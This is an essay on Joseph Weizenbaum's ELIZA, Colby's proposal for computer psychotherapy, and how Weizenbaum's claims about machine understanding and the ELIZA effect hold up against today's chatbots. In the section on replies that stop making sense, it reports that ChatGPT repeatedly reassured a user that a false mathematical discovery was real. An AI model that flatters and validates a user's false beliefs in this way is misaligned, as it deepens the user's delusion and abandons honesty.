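# Joseph Weizenbaum on machine understanding and computer therapy: his claims of 1966 to 1976 compared with today's chatbots

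## ELIZA, Colby's proposal, and what can be scored

Joseph Weizenbaum (1923–2008) was a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In the mid-1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations in English and that most histories count as the first chatbot. He spent much of the rest of his life arguing about what he had made. He wrote that people credit such a program with an understanding it lacks. He also came to believe that computers should not practise psychotherapy, a use that the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby proposed in 1966. Such machines barely existed when he wrote, but millions of people now talk to chatbots, some sold as companions and some built to deliver psychological treatment. Much of what Weizenbaum wrote between 1966 and 1976 can therefore now be compared with what happened.

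Weizenbaum came to these questions as a working programmer. His Jewish family left Nazi Germany in the 1930s, and he earned two mathematics degrees at Wayne University in Detroit. According to IEEE Computer Society's *Joseph Weizenbaum*, he worked at General Electric from 1955 to 1963, where he helped automate the processing of bank cheques. Before MIT he also spent time at Stanford, where he befriended Colby. The two men drew opposite lessons from the same kind of program. Colby had worked at a large state mental hospital whose patients were lucky to see a therapist once a month, according to 99% Invisible's *The ELIZA Effect*.

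### How ELIZA works

A user typed a sentence to ELIZA on a typewriter connected to a shared computer at MIT, then pressed the carriage return twice. The reply was printed on the same typewriter. Weizenbaum explained in *ELIZA* (1966) that the words the program reacted to and the replies it gave were stored in a separate file, the script, which anyone could edit or replace. The DOCTOR script made ELIZA answer roughly as a Rogerian psychotherapist would. Rogerian therapists follow Carl Rogers's client-centred therapy, in which the therapist largely reflects the client's own words back.

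ELIZA reads the sentence from left to right and looks up each word in the script's list of keywords. The longest list anyone had tried by 1966 held about fifty. As it reads, it swaps the first and second person, so that "my" becomes "your". Once it has found a keyword, it discards everything after the next comma or full stop, so it works on only one phrase at a time.

A sentence may contain several keywords, so each one has a rank. Weizenbaum gave the example "I know everybody laughed at me", in which both "I" and "everybody" are keywords. If ELIZA used the first keyword, it would give the dull reply "You say you know everybody laughed at you". Because "everybody" ranks higher, it replies "Who in particular are you thinking of". The ranking reflects Weizenbaum's own understanding that people who say "everybody" often have someone specific in mind.

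The winning keyword leads to a set of decomposition rules, which are templates for cutting a sentence into parts. Take "It seems that you hate me" and the rule

(0 YOU 0 ME)

where each 0 stands for any number of words. The rule fits, and it cuts the sentence into four parts: (1) "It seems that", (2) "you", (3) "hate", (4) "me". A reassembly rule then builds the answer:

(WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU)

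The 3 means "put the third part here", so the program prints WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I HATE YOU. The program does not analyze the word "hate" and would have copied "admire" or a nonsense word in the same way. Weizenbaum compared the procedure to a foreigner with a good ear and little English, who catches only "you" and "me" and wants to seem interested.

The script Weizenbaum printed with the article differs slightly from this textbook version. ELIZA first swaps the pronouns, turning the sentence into "It seems that I hate you", which matches the rule (0 I 0 YOU). The first reply on that rule's list is "Why do you think I hate you", and "What makes you think I hate you" is the third. ELIZA works through such a list in order before repeating a reply, which makes it look less mechanical than it is.

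When a sentence contains no keyword, ELIZA prints either a stock remark such as "Please go on" or something it has saved. Whenever "my" is the top keyword, the program saves a rewritten copy of the phrase. Near the start of the sample conversation that Weizenbaum published, the user types that her boyfriend made her come here. Many lines later she types the single word "Bullies", and ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come here. The program had found no keyword and printed the next item in a queue, though the reply reads like a therapist making a connection. Weizenbaum (1967) pointed out in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* that every other reply in that conversation depended only on the line the user had just typed.

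Weizenbaum chose a psychiatric interview because a psychiatrist can seem to know nothing about the world without giving himself away, as a partner in most conversations soon would. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has some purpose in asking. Weizenbaum therefore did not have to store facts about boats or anything else. In 1984 he told an interviewer that with ten more minutes' thought he might have come up with a bartender, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*. The illusion also depended on the user. People about to try DOCTOR were told to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist and to stay in that role, and by Weizenbaum's account of 1967 the replies deteriorated remarkably quickly when they left it.

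Today's chatbots run on large language models, which are trained on text instead of being given a script. Developers start with a network of adjustable numbers, often many billions of them, and run a very large amount of text through it. At each point the network predicts what comes next, and the training procedure shifts the numbers slightly to make the actual continuation more probable. Further training fits the model to hold conversations and carry out tasks. Nobody writes a rule for "you hate me", and the reply depends on the conversation so far rather than on one keyword. The patterns that produce the reply are spread across the numbers, and nobody can simply read them off.

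This difference matters for Weizenbaum's way of arguing. He opened the 1966 article by observing that a program loses its magic once someone explains it plainly enough for the observer to think "I could have written that". Anyone can reach that point with ELIZA by reading its script for an afternoon, but even the engineers who train a language model cannot reach it with their model. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, still groups the two together, arguing that neither has an explicit representation of meaning. He added that language models get about as lost as ELIZA when a conversation takes a new direction, which is no longer true.

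### Why Weizenbaum built it

The popular story is that ELIZA was a joke mocking therapists or artificial intelligence, and that people failed to get it. A magazine passage reposted by eMHIC, a digital mental health network, is typical: "Weizenbaum made Eliza as satire." Weizenbaum himself contributed to this story. Pamela McCorduck, who interviewed him for her 1979 history of the field, wrote that ELIZA was meant to simulate or caricature a Rogerian therapist, and she credited the word "caricature" to him.

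Shrager thinks this later gloss hides ELIZA's original purpose as a platform for research on how people interpret what a machine tells them. He starts from the article's full title, which describes a program "for the study of" communication between people and machines. The article also proposes experiments in which researchers would degrade ELIZA's performance step by step to find the point at which people stop believing in it, or vary what people are told about their partner beforehand. An unpublished outline in Weizenbaum's papers at MIT describes plans for further studies of conversations in which one side feels understood although the other has understood only a fragment.

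In 1962, before ELIZA, Weizenbaum published a short article called "How to Make a Computer Appear Intelligent", about a program that played the board game gomoku. He suggested, with some malice, measuring the success of artificial intelligence by multiplying the percentage of observers a program fools by the time they take to catch on.

The reasons Weizenbaum gave in 1966 are technical and psychological, and none of them is mockery, which is enough to reject the satire story. The evidence that research on interpretation was his main aim is weaker. The five "fundamental technical problems" in the article's abstract all concern handling text, and Smithsonian magazine describes his goal as demonstrating technical capacity. Shrager acknowledges that Weizenbaum never ran the experiments he proposed, although a group at Massachusetts General Hospital did use ELIZA to study conversation between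 two parties. Weizenbaum probably had both purposes, since he had a new text-handling language to show off and was already suspicious of the effect such programs have on people.

The idea that ELIZA was simply a chatbot is only partly true, and it can be traced to early copies of the program. Soon after the article appeared, Bernie Cosell, a programmer at a company near MIT, wrote his own version in the language Lisp, which spread through universities over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. In 1977 a hobbyist magazine printed another version in BASIC, short enough for owners of the first home computers to type in. Both versions copied the therapist, so most people knew ELIZA only in that role. Weizenbaum's own code was missing until researchers found it in the MIT archives in 2021.

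Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025), introducing their book *Inventing ELIZA* (2026), count at least five versions of the program between 1965 and 1968 or later. They also list scripts that had nothing to do with therapy, including a mathematics tutor and a parody of Richard Nixon. Teachers at MIT and Harvard used the later versions with students. Weizenbaum himself wrote in 1967 that ELIZA was the name of a family of programs and that DOCTOR was one member of it. "The first chatbot" is therefore a fair description of ELIZA running DOCTOR but too narrow for the whole family.

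### Colby's proposal

A month after the ELIZA article, Colby, Watt and Gilbert (1966) published *A computer method of psychotherapy*, a five-page "preliminary communication" in a psychiatric journal. They proposed that a patient type whatever he liked and a computer answer him. The conversation was meant to help him as one with a psychotherapist would. Weizenbaum would spend years opposing this idea.

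Colby had the state hospitals in mind. McCorduck, who worked at Stanford at the time, recalls in *The Promise of the Doctor Program* (2020) that he thought patients who could talk to an artificial therapist whenever they wanted would be better off, whatever its drawbacks, than with one human session a month. He did not think he was dehumanising psychiatry. In 1967 he said that herding thousands of patients into such hospitals dehumanised them, and that computers might help undo some of it.

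The 1966 paper by Colby and his co-authors is remembered for its claim, quoted here from eMHIC's repost, that a computer system designed for the purpose could handle "several hundred patients an hour". The figure is less outlandish than it sounds, because computers such as MIT's already divided their time among many typewriters, so that each user seemed to have the machine to himself. Colby and his co-authors added that the human therapist "would not be replaced". He would help to design and run the system, and would become more efficient because he was no longer limited to one patient at a time.

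The estimate is of how many people could type to a computer in an hour. It does not cover how many of them would get better, a harder question that a preliminary communication could not answer. The proposal also kept a role for the therapist in the system but not in the conversation, which was the subject of Weizenbaum's later quarrel with Colby.

Weizenbaum and Colby also fell out over credit. Weizenbaum complained that Colby's program was merely a version of ELIZA, and Colby replied that he had put real, if primitive, psychiatric skill into it. McCorduck calls Colby's program "Doctor", which has confused readers because DOCTOR is also the name of Weizenbaum's script.

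### Which claims events can score

Weizenbaum's position moved over ten years, and people often quote the last stage of it as if he had held it from the start. Four texts matter most:

- 1966, *ELIZA*: the description of the program, with a few pages on why people believe in it and a warning that "a certain danger lurks there".
- 1967, *Contextual Understanding by Computers*: a newer version of the program, and a theory of what it could mean for a machine to understand.
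- 1972, "On the Impact of the Computer on Society": an essay in the journal *Science* on the indirect effects of computers. *The Limits of Computation* credits him with foreseeing in that year how hard it would be to contest a computer's decision.
- 1976, *Computer Power and Human Reason*: the book in which he argued that some tasks should never go to computers, psychotherapy among them.

These texts contain claims of quite different kinds, and it would be a mistake to give them all the same sort of mark.

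Some of Weizenbaum's claims are forecasts. In 1967 he mentioned Colby's plan to use conversational programs with real patients and predicted that unsolved technical problems would postpone it "for yet a very long time". He raised no moral objection there. He wrote that psychotherapy was not his field and that the work might conceivably lead to some therapeutic developments. Scoring his prediction against later events requires two decisions that he left open. He named no year, so the scorer must decide how long "very long" is. He also did not say whether success would mean a program that patients talk to or a program that makes them well, and the two could arrive decades apart. His reason needs a separate check, since something other than the technology might have caused a delay.

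Other claims are about causes or concepts, and no single event will settle them. Weizenbaum's claim that users themselves largely supply the feeling of being understood by ELIZA is causal. The experiments he sketched in 1966 are the right kind of test for it. They would hold the program fixed and change what people believe about it, or hold the beliefs fixed and change the program. His view that understanding is always relative to some purpose is conceptual. Evidence about what machines can do is relevant to it, but settling it also requires an argument about what "understanding" should mean.

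Weizenbaum's moral judgments are harder to score and need to be read one at a time, as two sentences from his 1976 book show, both quoted by Smithsonian magazine. In one, he reasons that since nobody yet knows how to make computers wise, nobody should now give them tasks that demand wisdom. That argument would no longer hold if someone found a way to make computers wise, as he acknowledges with the word "now". In the other, he holds that there are things computers ought not to do whether or not they can do them. No benchmark or clinical trial could refute that judgment, because it does not depend on what computers can do.

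Colby's moral case also has factual premises, and more of them. An imperfect program is better than no help only if the patient would otherwise have had no help, the program does some good, and it does not do enough harm to cancel that good. In 1966 he could cite the state hospitals as evidence for the first premise, but he had no evidence yet for the other two.

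## Whether machines can understand language

In 1967 Weizenbaum wrote that some of his own programs had understood what people told them, in a limited sense that he carefully defined. By 1976 he was arguing that a computer's intelligence would always remain alien to part of human life. The two positions are easier to reconcile than they seem, but they need different tests.

### Understanding for a purpose

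Weizenbaum's definition of understanding starts with people. He argued that a listener makes sense of a remark by fitting it into what he already believes, and that these beliefs come from his whole life. To be certain of being understood, a speaker would need to know all of those beliefs, which would amount to having lived the listener's life. So no human being fully understands another, and no test of understanding is completely reliable. People get by because they understand one another well enough for whatever they are doing, as when a shop assistant brings a customer the right shoes.

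Weizenbaum wanted to judge machines by the same standard, "understanding as limited by some objective". He argued that people who insist no machine will ever understand a certain idea can therefore only mean that the idea serves purposes they think unsuitable for machines. Even then, he added, the machine would be no more handicapped than he was, as a man, in trying to understand female jealousy.

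Much of the practical work of understanding language is keeping track of context. Weizenbaum pictured a conversation as a tree. The opening subject is at the top, each new subject opens a branch below it, and the speakers can return to an earlier point and start another branch. Cocktail-party chatter forms almost a straight line because nobody returns to an earlier subject. Two physicists puzzling over an experiment keep returning to earlier points, and they have probably succeeded when they get back to the question they began with.

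DOCTOR could interpret some replies in context. Weizenbaum attached extra instructions to some of its templates, which specified how to interpret what the user typed after a match. In his example, the user gives a reason beginning with "because", and the program asks whether that is the real reason. The user types "Maybe". The program treats this as a no and asks for a better reason. A few lines later the user has a headache, the program suggests a psychological cause, and the user again types "Maybe". This time the program treats it as a yes, because it follows a different rule in each branch and has no general meaning for the word.

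A newer version of ELIZA could also calculate, and Weizenbaum wrote a script for it that, unlike DOCTOR, exposed misunderstandings rather than hiding them. A user typed in some rules of geometry, gave the radius of a ball as 10 and asked for its area. The program had no information about balls, so it asked whether to treat the ball as a circle. The user typed "no", then agreed when the program proposed a sphere, and the program printed the correct area, about 1,256.6. Another script, by the MIT physics teacher Edwin Taylor, quizzed a student on how to synchronise clocks in New York and San Francisco.

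Weizenbaum wrote that we feel understood when someone asks relevant questions and finally answers our question or solves our problem. He concluded that, by those criteria, his programs had understood. Today's chatbots meet the same criteria across far more subjects than anyone could have written scripts for. But the criteria are lenient, since the geometry script met them with about a dozen keywords, as long as nobody changed the subject. Weizenbaum acknowledged that understanding language in general was still out of reach.

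### A forecast for the 1970s

Five years later he was fairly hopeful about the wider problem. Weizenbaum (1972) wrote in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* that "perhaps by the end of the present decade" specialists such as physicians, chemists and mathematicians would converse with computers in natural language.

Whether this forecast came true depends on what counts as conversing. In the early 1970s William Woods's LUNAR system was already answering geologists' typed English questions about Moon rocks. If looking things up in one database is enough, the forecast was safe when Weizenbaum made it. If a physician has to be able to talk through a case, it came true only with the large language models of the 2020s, about forty years late. That is the more natural reading of "converse", so I count the forecast as a miss in which Weizenbaum, for once, expected too much of the machines,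 though he hedged it with "perhaps".

Weizenbaum compared linguists such as Noam Chomsky to physicists who write down the equations that any cyclist must satisfy. He compared people who build language programs to engineers making a machine that rides a bicycle by rules of thumb, such as shifting its weight when it tips. Such a machine might ride well without helping anyone understand riding. He thought this kind of success would tempt people to believe that the computer had captured "something of the essence of man". Language models fit the comparison closely, since their developers got fluent conversation without first settling on a theory of language.

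### The argument of 1976

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* Weizenbaum no longer asked only whether a machine understands well enough for some purpose. He argued in three steps:

1. Nobody can put a bound, in principle, on how intelligent a computer might become (page 210).
2. A computer's "socialization", the way it acquires knowledge from experience of the world, must differ from a human being's.
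3. Its intelligence must therefore always be alien to human intelligence over a certain range of human affairs (page 213).

The conclusion also depends on the premise that some human affairs make sense only to someone who has lived a human life. Weizenbaum came close to this in 1967, when he wrote that all people have some basis for understanding one another because they share experiences such as being born of mothers. He then treated the gap between lives as a matter of degree, but in 1976 he claimed that no computer could ever close it.

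John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", reviewed the book and took its first main point to be that computers cannot be made to reason as powerfully as humans. Weizenbaum (1976) replied that April in *A Response to John McCarthy*, quoting page 210 of the book and adding, "Nowhere do I limit the computer's 'reasoning power.'" He also cited page 198, where he had called it wrong to argue that computers cannot do something merely because nobody yet knows how. McCarthy had misread him, and the same misreading is common today. The first step of the 1976 argument allows for a machine that reasons brilliantly, so such a machine is not a counterexample to it.

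A passage on page 227 makes the argument harder to test. In it, as quoted in *The Limits of Computation*, Weizenbaum wrote that computers may sometimes reach "correct" legal or psychiatric decisions, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". So "alien" might mean that a machine will misread human affairs in ways people can notice, or that it will read them correctly for unacceptable reasons. Experiments on what chatbots write can detect a misreading, but they reveal much less about the reasons behind a correct reading.

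### Performance and conversation today

Nothing since 1976 has established the bound that Weizenbaum could not see. *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark published in November, tests language models on carrying out a series of requests with software tools. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on the first request in each series, a task no program of the 1960s or 1970s could have attempted.

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a person exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and has to say which is which. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran it with 284 students and paid online participants. In each of 1,023 games, an interrogator chatted with a human and a machine side by side for up to five minutes. Interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of its games, more often than they chose the actual person. They took Meta's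 LLaMa-3.1 for the human in 56% of its games, and a version of ELIZA running DOCTOR in 23%.

The researchers instructed the two language models to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang and does not know much about the world. When told only to pass for human, GPT-4.5 fell to 36% and LLaMa to 38%. GPT-4o, which was tested only with those basic instructions, got 21%, slightly less than ELIZA. An earlier paper, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), also found ELIZA slightly ahead of GPT-3.5, by 22% to 20%. Many of those who chose ELIZA in 2025 did so because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI, so its score does not mean that a fifth of the public thinks it understands them.

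Interrogators mostly made small talk, and only about one game in eight included questions testing knowledge or reasoning, so Jones and Bergen call the Turing test a test of humanlikeness and not a direct test of intelligence. Philosophers still disagree about what a pass proves. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, distinguishes three positions: that the models passed and therefore think, that they passed but are not intelligent, and that they did not pass. The result has a narrower bearing on Weizenbaum's argument. Even if GPT-4.5 is an alien intelligence, it usually went undetected in casual conversations that typically lasted about four minutes.

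Language models have a weakness in longer tasks. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 tasks, including programming and arithmetic, and split each into pieces. Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, which suggests three hours. Then the user mentions that two melt every 15 minutes, which changes the answer to five. A model that has already answered "three" has to redo the calculation.

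Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was on average 39% lower when the task arrived in pieces during a conversation than when the model received it all at once. Models kept about 95% of their performance when all the pieces arrived together in one list, so rewording was not the main cause of the drop. Their best attempts got only somewhat worse, but the gap between good and bad attempts at the same task more than doubled. Models tended to guess early and then build on the guess. In terms of Weizenbaum's tree, they failed to return to a higher point when a new fact changed something there.

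Newer models still do this, though less. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team later retested models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33%, though some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python programming. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (September 2026) tested models that could look up documents. The best of them, 5.6 Luna, still lost an average of 5.4 points out of 100 when questions arrived in pieces. On *ToolTurns*, Opus 4.8 fell from 74.7% to 68.6% by the second follow-up request. Some of that drop may come from the scoring, since the automated judge could not see evidence the model had gathered earlier in the conversation.

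The losses also appear with questions from real patients. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the opening medical question to 59.0 by the second follow-up. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) reports that accuracy falls by up to about 30% when users revise a request partway through, and *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (October 2026) traces some errors to models treating a withdrawn instruction as still in force. Today's models handle far more context than ELIZA did, but they can still fail at a more complex version of the "maybe" problem, in which earlier words remain in the transcript but no longer count in the same way.

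### Testing human affairs

Quarrels between couples are closer to the human affairs Weizenbaum had in mind. In *When ELIZA meets therapists*, Hatch, Goodman and colleagues (2025) compared how 13 professionals, mostly psychologists, and ChatGPT running GPT-4 replied to 18 short scenes from couple therapy. Each professional answered nine scenes and knew about the contest. ChatGPT's prompt described good therapeutic practice. Panels picked the best human and the best ChatGPT reply to each scene, and 830 American adults then read one of the two, guessed who had written it and rated it for qualities such as empathy.

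Readers did little better than chance at guessing whether a therapist or ChatGPT had written a reply. They recognised therapists' replies 56.1% of the time and ChatGPT's 51.2%. They also rated ChatGPT's replies slightly higher, at 27.7 against 26.1 on a scale from 5 to 35. Their ratings seem to have depended more on who they thought had written a reply than on who had actually written it. Replies they attributed to a therapist averaged 29.5, compared with 23.8 for those they attributed to ChatGPT.

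ChatGPT's replies were nearly twice as long, which may account for some of its lead. A more serious limit is that the couples were invented and nobody answered the replies, so the study left out the follow-up messages on which language models do worst. Still, an intelligence alien to marriage might have been expected to write something that sounded wrong in 18 attempts, and readers rarely noticed anything of the kind. This is evidence against Weizenbaum if he meant that machines would visibly misread such matters in a short written exchange, but the study does not test his claim if he meant that they would reach good replies on unacceptable grounds.

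### Whether human writing makes up for a different life

In 1976 a computer's knowledge came from its programmers and its own instruments. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, including writing about jealousy, illness and grief. Its "life" is as unlike ours as Weizenbaum supposed, but much of that writing records human lives. People also rely on such records. A therapist who has never been divorced can help someone who has, partly because other people have described divorce to her. Weizenbaum's 1967 remark about jealousy allows for such second-hand understanding, so learning from text weakens the argument that a machine whose life is unlike ours must have an alien intelligence.

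It does not remove the step, because writing may leave out what matters. Birhane and McGann (2024) argue in *Large Models of What?* that many claims about language models assume, without foundation, that a language is a complete thing and that data can capture it.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Lancaster University who began studying conversation with machines at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, makes a stronger objection. In *Why Computers Still Can't Chat*, Suchman (2026) argues that the important differences between people and machines have remained through every change of technique since ELIZA. In her view, people make themselves understood jointly, as they go along, in an open world that they share. When two people are carrying a sofa downstairs and one calls "a bit more", the meaning depends on the stairs, the weight and what the other is already doing. A computer can work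 only with digital input, and Suchman holds that the human capacity cannot be reduced to such input. Neither more text nor cameras would therefore close the gap, in her view, because both provide only digital input.

Pütz accepts much of this and asks how chatbots manage to converse anyway. He examined how speakers notice and fix misunderstandings, which conversation analysts call repair. He found that chatbots manage repair by using feedback from the human, without understanding what is going on. On his account, people and chatbots can make sense together, with people contributing most of the effort.

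The strongest reply to Suchman comes from engineering, although it wasn't written as one. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the losses to a mismatch between what users intend and how models interpret it, rather than to a lack of ability. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes training that removes much of the problem. The researchers taught models to hold back until they had the whole task, using the models' own answers to complete, single-message versions as a guide. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, improved from 44.7% to 71.7% on tasks that arrived in pieces. The training gave the model no body and no share in anyone's life, so it should not have helped nearly so much if the lack of a human life had caused those failures.

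I think that reply works against anyone who treats getting lost in conversation as proof that machines cannot understand. It works less well against Suchman, because each of those tasks had a fixed goal before the conversation began, and her argument is about people who work out what they mean while talking. In the closest tests so far, users change their minds, and models still do badly.

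## Why people feel understood by a program

People can feel understood by a program that has understood nothing. This is usually called the ELIZA effect, the tendency to credit a program with understanding or feeling because of how it converses. In the 1990s the sociologist Sherry Turkle defined it as treating responsive programs as more intelligent than they are. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter defined it as reading too much understanding into words that a computer has strung together. It is unclear who coined the name. IEEE Spectrum attributes it to Weizenbaum, but his articles of 1966, 1967 and 1972 do not contain it. It was circulating in online forums by 1991 and is probably older.

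The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, uses the term *ELIZA effect* more broadly, for any association people bring to a familiar sign, such as expecting "+" to mean addition in a programming language. AI researchers are also prone to this version of the effect. Talbott (1995), in *And the Word Became Mechanical*, recalls that the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained in 1976 that his colleagues gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL. McDermott suggested renaming such a part G0034 and then trying to convince anyone that it understood something.

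Even in its ordinary sense, people use the term for at least five things:

- Feeling heard: a user comes away with the sense that someone has listened.
- Confiding: a user types something private.
- Attachment: a user wants the program's company and would miss it.
- Belief in a mind: a user thinks the program understands or is conscious.
- Delusion: a user holds a false belief and keeps it against plain evidence, in a way a psychiatrist would treat as a symptom.

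These can occur separately. Someone who confides in a program, or misses it, need not be wrong about anything.

### The secretary

Weizenbaum's best-known evidence is a story about his secretary. He told it at least twice and drew different lessons from it. In the 1967 version, she had watched him work on the program for a long time and then asked to try it. "Of course, she knew she was talking to a machine," Weizenbaum wrote. After typing a few sentences, she asked him to leave the room. He offered this as proof that the program kept up the illusion of understanding. His only criticism was that it did so by hiding its misunderstandings.

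In his 1976 book, which Talbott quotes, Weizenbaum also recalls suggesting that he rig the system so that he could read everyone's conversations. People accused him of planning to spy on their intimate thoughts. By 1976 he had concluded that very short exposures to a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

In both stories, people wanted privacy from other people, so neither shows a delusion or even a false belief. The secretary's employer was watching her type, and she wanted privacy from him. People also hide their diaries without thinking that the notebook understands them. The protests over the recordings were likewise about a human reader, and secretly reading such conversations would indeed have been spying. Newcomers to DOCTOR were told to pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist, so typing something personal was part of the exercise, though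 Weizenbaum did not record whether his secretary had received these instructions.

Talbott doubts that the secretary was deluded. He argues that words have always come from people, and that she was used to telephones and other machines that carry them. She was probably just responding to the words, without asking who or what was behind them. She could also reasonably feel that a mind had considered how to answer remarks like hers, because Weizenbaum had written the replies. This explanation fits DOCTOR well but fits a language model less well, because no person composed the model's reply in advance, although the model learned from what people wrote.

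Other sources give better evidence of false belief. Weizenbaum's 1966 article, as quoted in Smithsonian magazine, reported that some people had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. Invention & Technology's *Joe and Eliza* quotes an MIT professor who was amazed at how many people did not understand they were talking to a computer. But these people thought a person was typing, which is the mistake a Turing test measures, and did not think that a computer had a mind.

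Knowing that the partner is a machine may make confiding easier. McCorduck watched the visiting computer scientist Yershov try the Stanford program Doctor. Yershov typed that he was tired from travelling, and the program replied, "Tell me about your family." While several people watched, he typed intimate worries about his wife and children, though he knew he was talking to a program.

In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Lucas, Gratch and colleagues had participants answer personal questions from an animated interviewer on a screen. They led some participants to believe that a computer was running the interviewer, and others that a person was. Those who thought it was a computer reported less fear of disclosing things and showed sadness more openly. Confiding in a machine is sensible if it cannot think less of you and nobody else reads the transcript.

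### Explaining the program

Weizenbaum wrote in 1966 that explaining a program dispels its magic. His remark was about how people judge the program. Once they see how it works, he wrote, they move it from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios. People often repeat the remark as if it also described what users feel.

The feeling of being understood by a program is hard to dispel. According to IEEE Spectrum, people who had opened up to ELIZA still felt close to it after Weizenbaum explained how it worked. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I* recounts that in September 2023 OpenAI's head of safety talked to ChatGPT about stress and work-life balance, using its new voice mode. She knew it was software, but wrote afterwards that she "felt heard & warm".

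Experiments support these anecdotes. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI Can Help People Feel Heard, but an AI Label Diminishes This Impact*, had people describe a difficult situation and then read a reply. Replies written by AI made them feel more heard than replies written by humans. Learning that a reply came from an AI weakened this feeling but did not eliminate it. Similarly, readers of the couple-therapy replies gave lower marks to those they attributed to ChatGPT.

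Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) came close to running the experiment that Weizenbaum had sketched in 1966. In *Influencing Human–AI Interaction by Priming Beliefs About AI*, they gave 310 people the same chatbot but told each person that it had either caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives. Those who believed it cared found it more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job.

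This supports Weizenbaum's view that users supply part of the feeling themselves. But the researchers tested both a GPT-3 chatbot and a simple rule-based program modelled on ELIZA, and people's expectations had a larger effect with GPT-3. A more capable program gives hopeful users more material for that feeling, so the effect depends on the program as well as the user.

### When the replies stop making sense

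In 1967 Weizenbaum also described how the illusion ends. A user starts with generous assumptions about his partner and keeps them as long as he can make the replies fit. An odd reply may even raise his opinion of the partner, because he thinks up a subtle reason for it. But he will not defend his illusion "against all odds", and when his excuses become too many and contradict each other, he replaces it with another view, such as "He is not, after all, as smart as I thought he was".

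Weizenbaum's prediction that users' image of a program would collapse fits ELIZA's users well. In Jones and Bergen's Turing test, most interrogators saw through ELIZA within five minutes. The prediction only partly fits companion chatbots, which people use as friends, confidants or partners. In February 2023 the company behind the companion app Replika removed its erotic role play, and many users found that their companions had turned cold overnight. Many grieved, and some said the company had lobotomised their partner. Their old image of the companion did collapse, as Weizenbaum had predicted, but they often came to see an injured friend rather than a machine.

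A fluent chatbot may never produce the nonsense that would break the illusion. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman described such a case in the August 2025 New York Times article *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral*. A corporate recruiter near Toronto, with no history of mental illness, spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT and came to believe he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula. He asked the chatbot for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time its answer reassured him. He gave up the belief after putting the idea to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which replied that it was almost certainly untrue.

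The recruiter knew that ChatGPT was a program. His false belief was about mathematics, and the chatbot kept endorsing it. Weizenbaum's users had to overlook bad replies to keep their illusion, whereas this man looked for contradiction and found none. So the 1967 claim may be right about people but offer them little protection now.

### Attachment and loneliness

How much companion chatbots reduce loneliness depends a good deal on how long researchers follow the people using them. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues (2025) found clear short-term benefits. In one experiment, talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, and more than watching YouTube videos. In another, the chatbot reduced loneliness consistently over a week. The benefit depended especially on whether the chatbot made people feel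 heard. Weizenbaum called this feeling an illusion, but it seems to do some good.

A month-long study had less encouraging results. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to typing, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or any topic the participant liked. Neither assignment made much consistent difference, but people who chose to spend more time with the chatbot were lonelier, socialised less, depended on it more and had more trouble controlling their use.

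The researchers randomly assigned only the voice and the subject of conversation, so the trial does not show that heavy use caused any of this. Lonely people may simply talk to chatbots more. Every participant used ChatGPT, so there was also no comparison group without a chatbot.

The same doubt applies to *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), in which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. People with few friends were more likely to use it for company. Those who did reported lower well-being, particularly if they used it intensively, disclosed a lot and had little support from other people.

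Averages also hide users to whom a companion chatbot matters enormously. For *Loneliness and Suicide Mitigation for Students Using GPT3-Enabled Chatbots* (2024), Maples, Cerit and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika. Thirty said, without being asked, that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. The study had no comparison group, and people who dislike an app are less likely to be surveyed about it. Still, it would be rash to dismiss all thirty reports. These findings could all be true, since a chatbot could easily comfort most of its users for an evening, save a few lives and make some heavy users more isolated.

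### Harm from attribution

By 1972 Weizenbaum was arguing much more broadly that most of the harm computers might do was "much more a function of properties people attribute to computers" than of what computers can be made to do. He did not blame the public, because he thought laypeople had little choice but to believe the computer profession's propaganda, which the press amplified. He therefore asked his colleagues to be modest.

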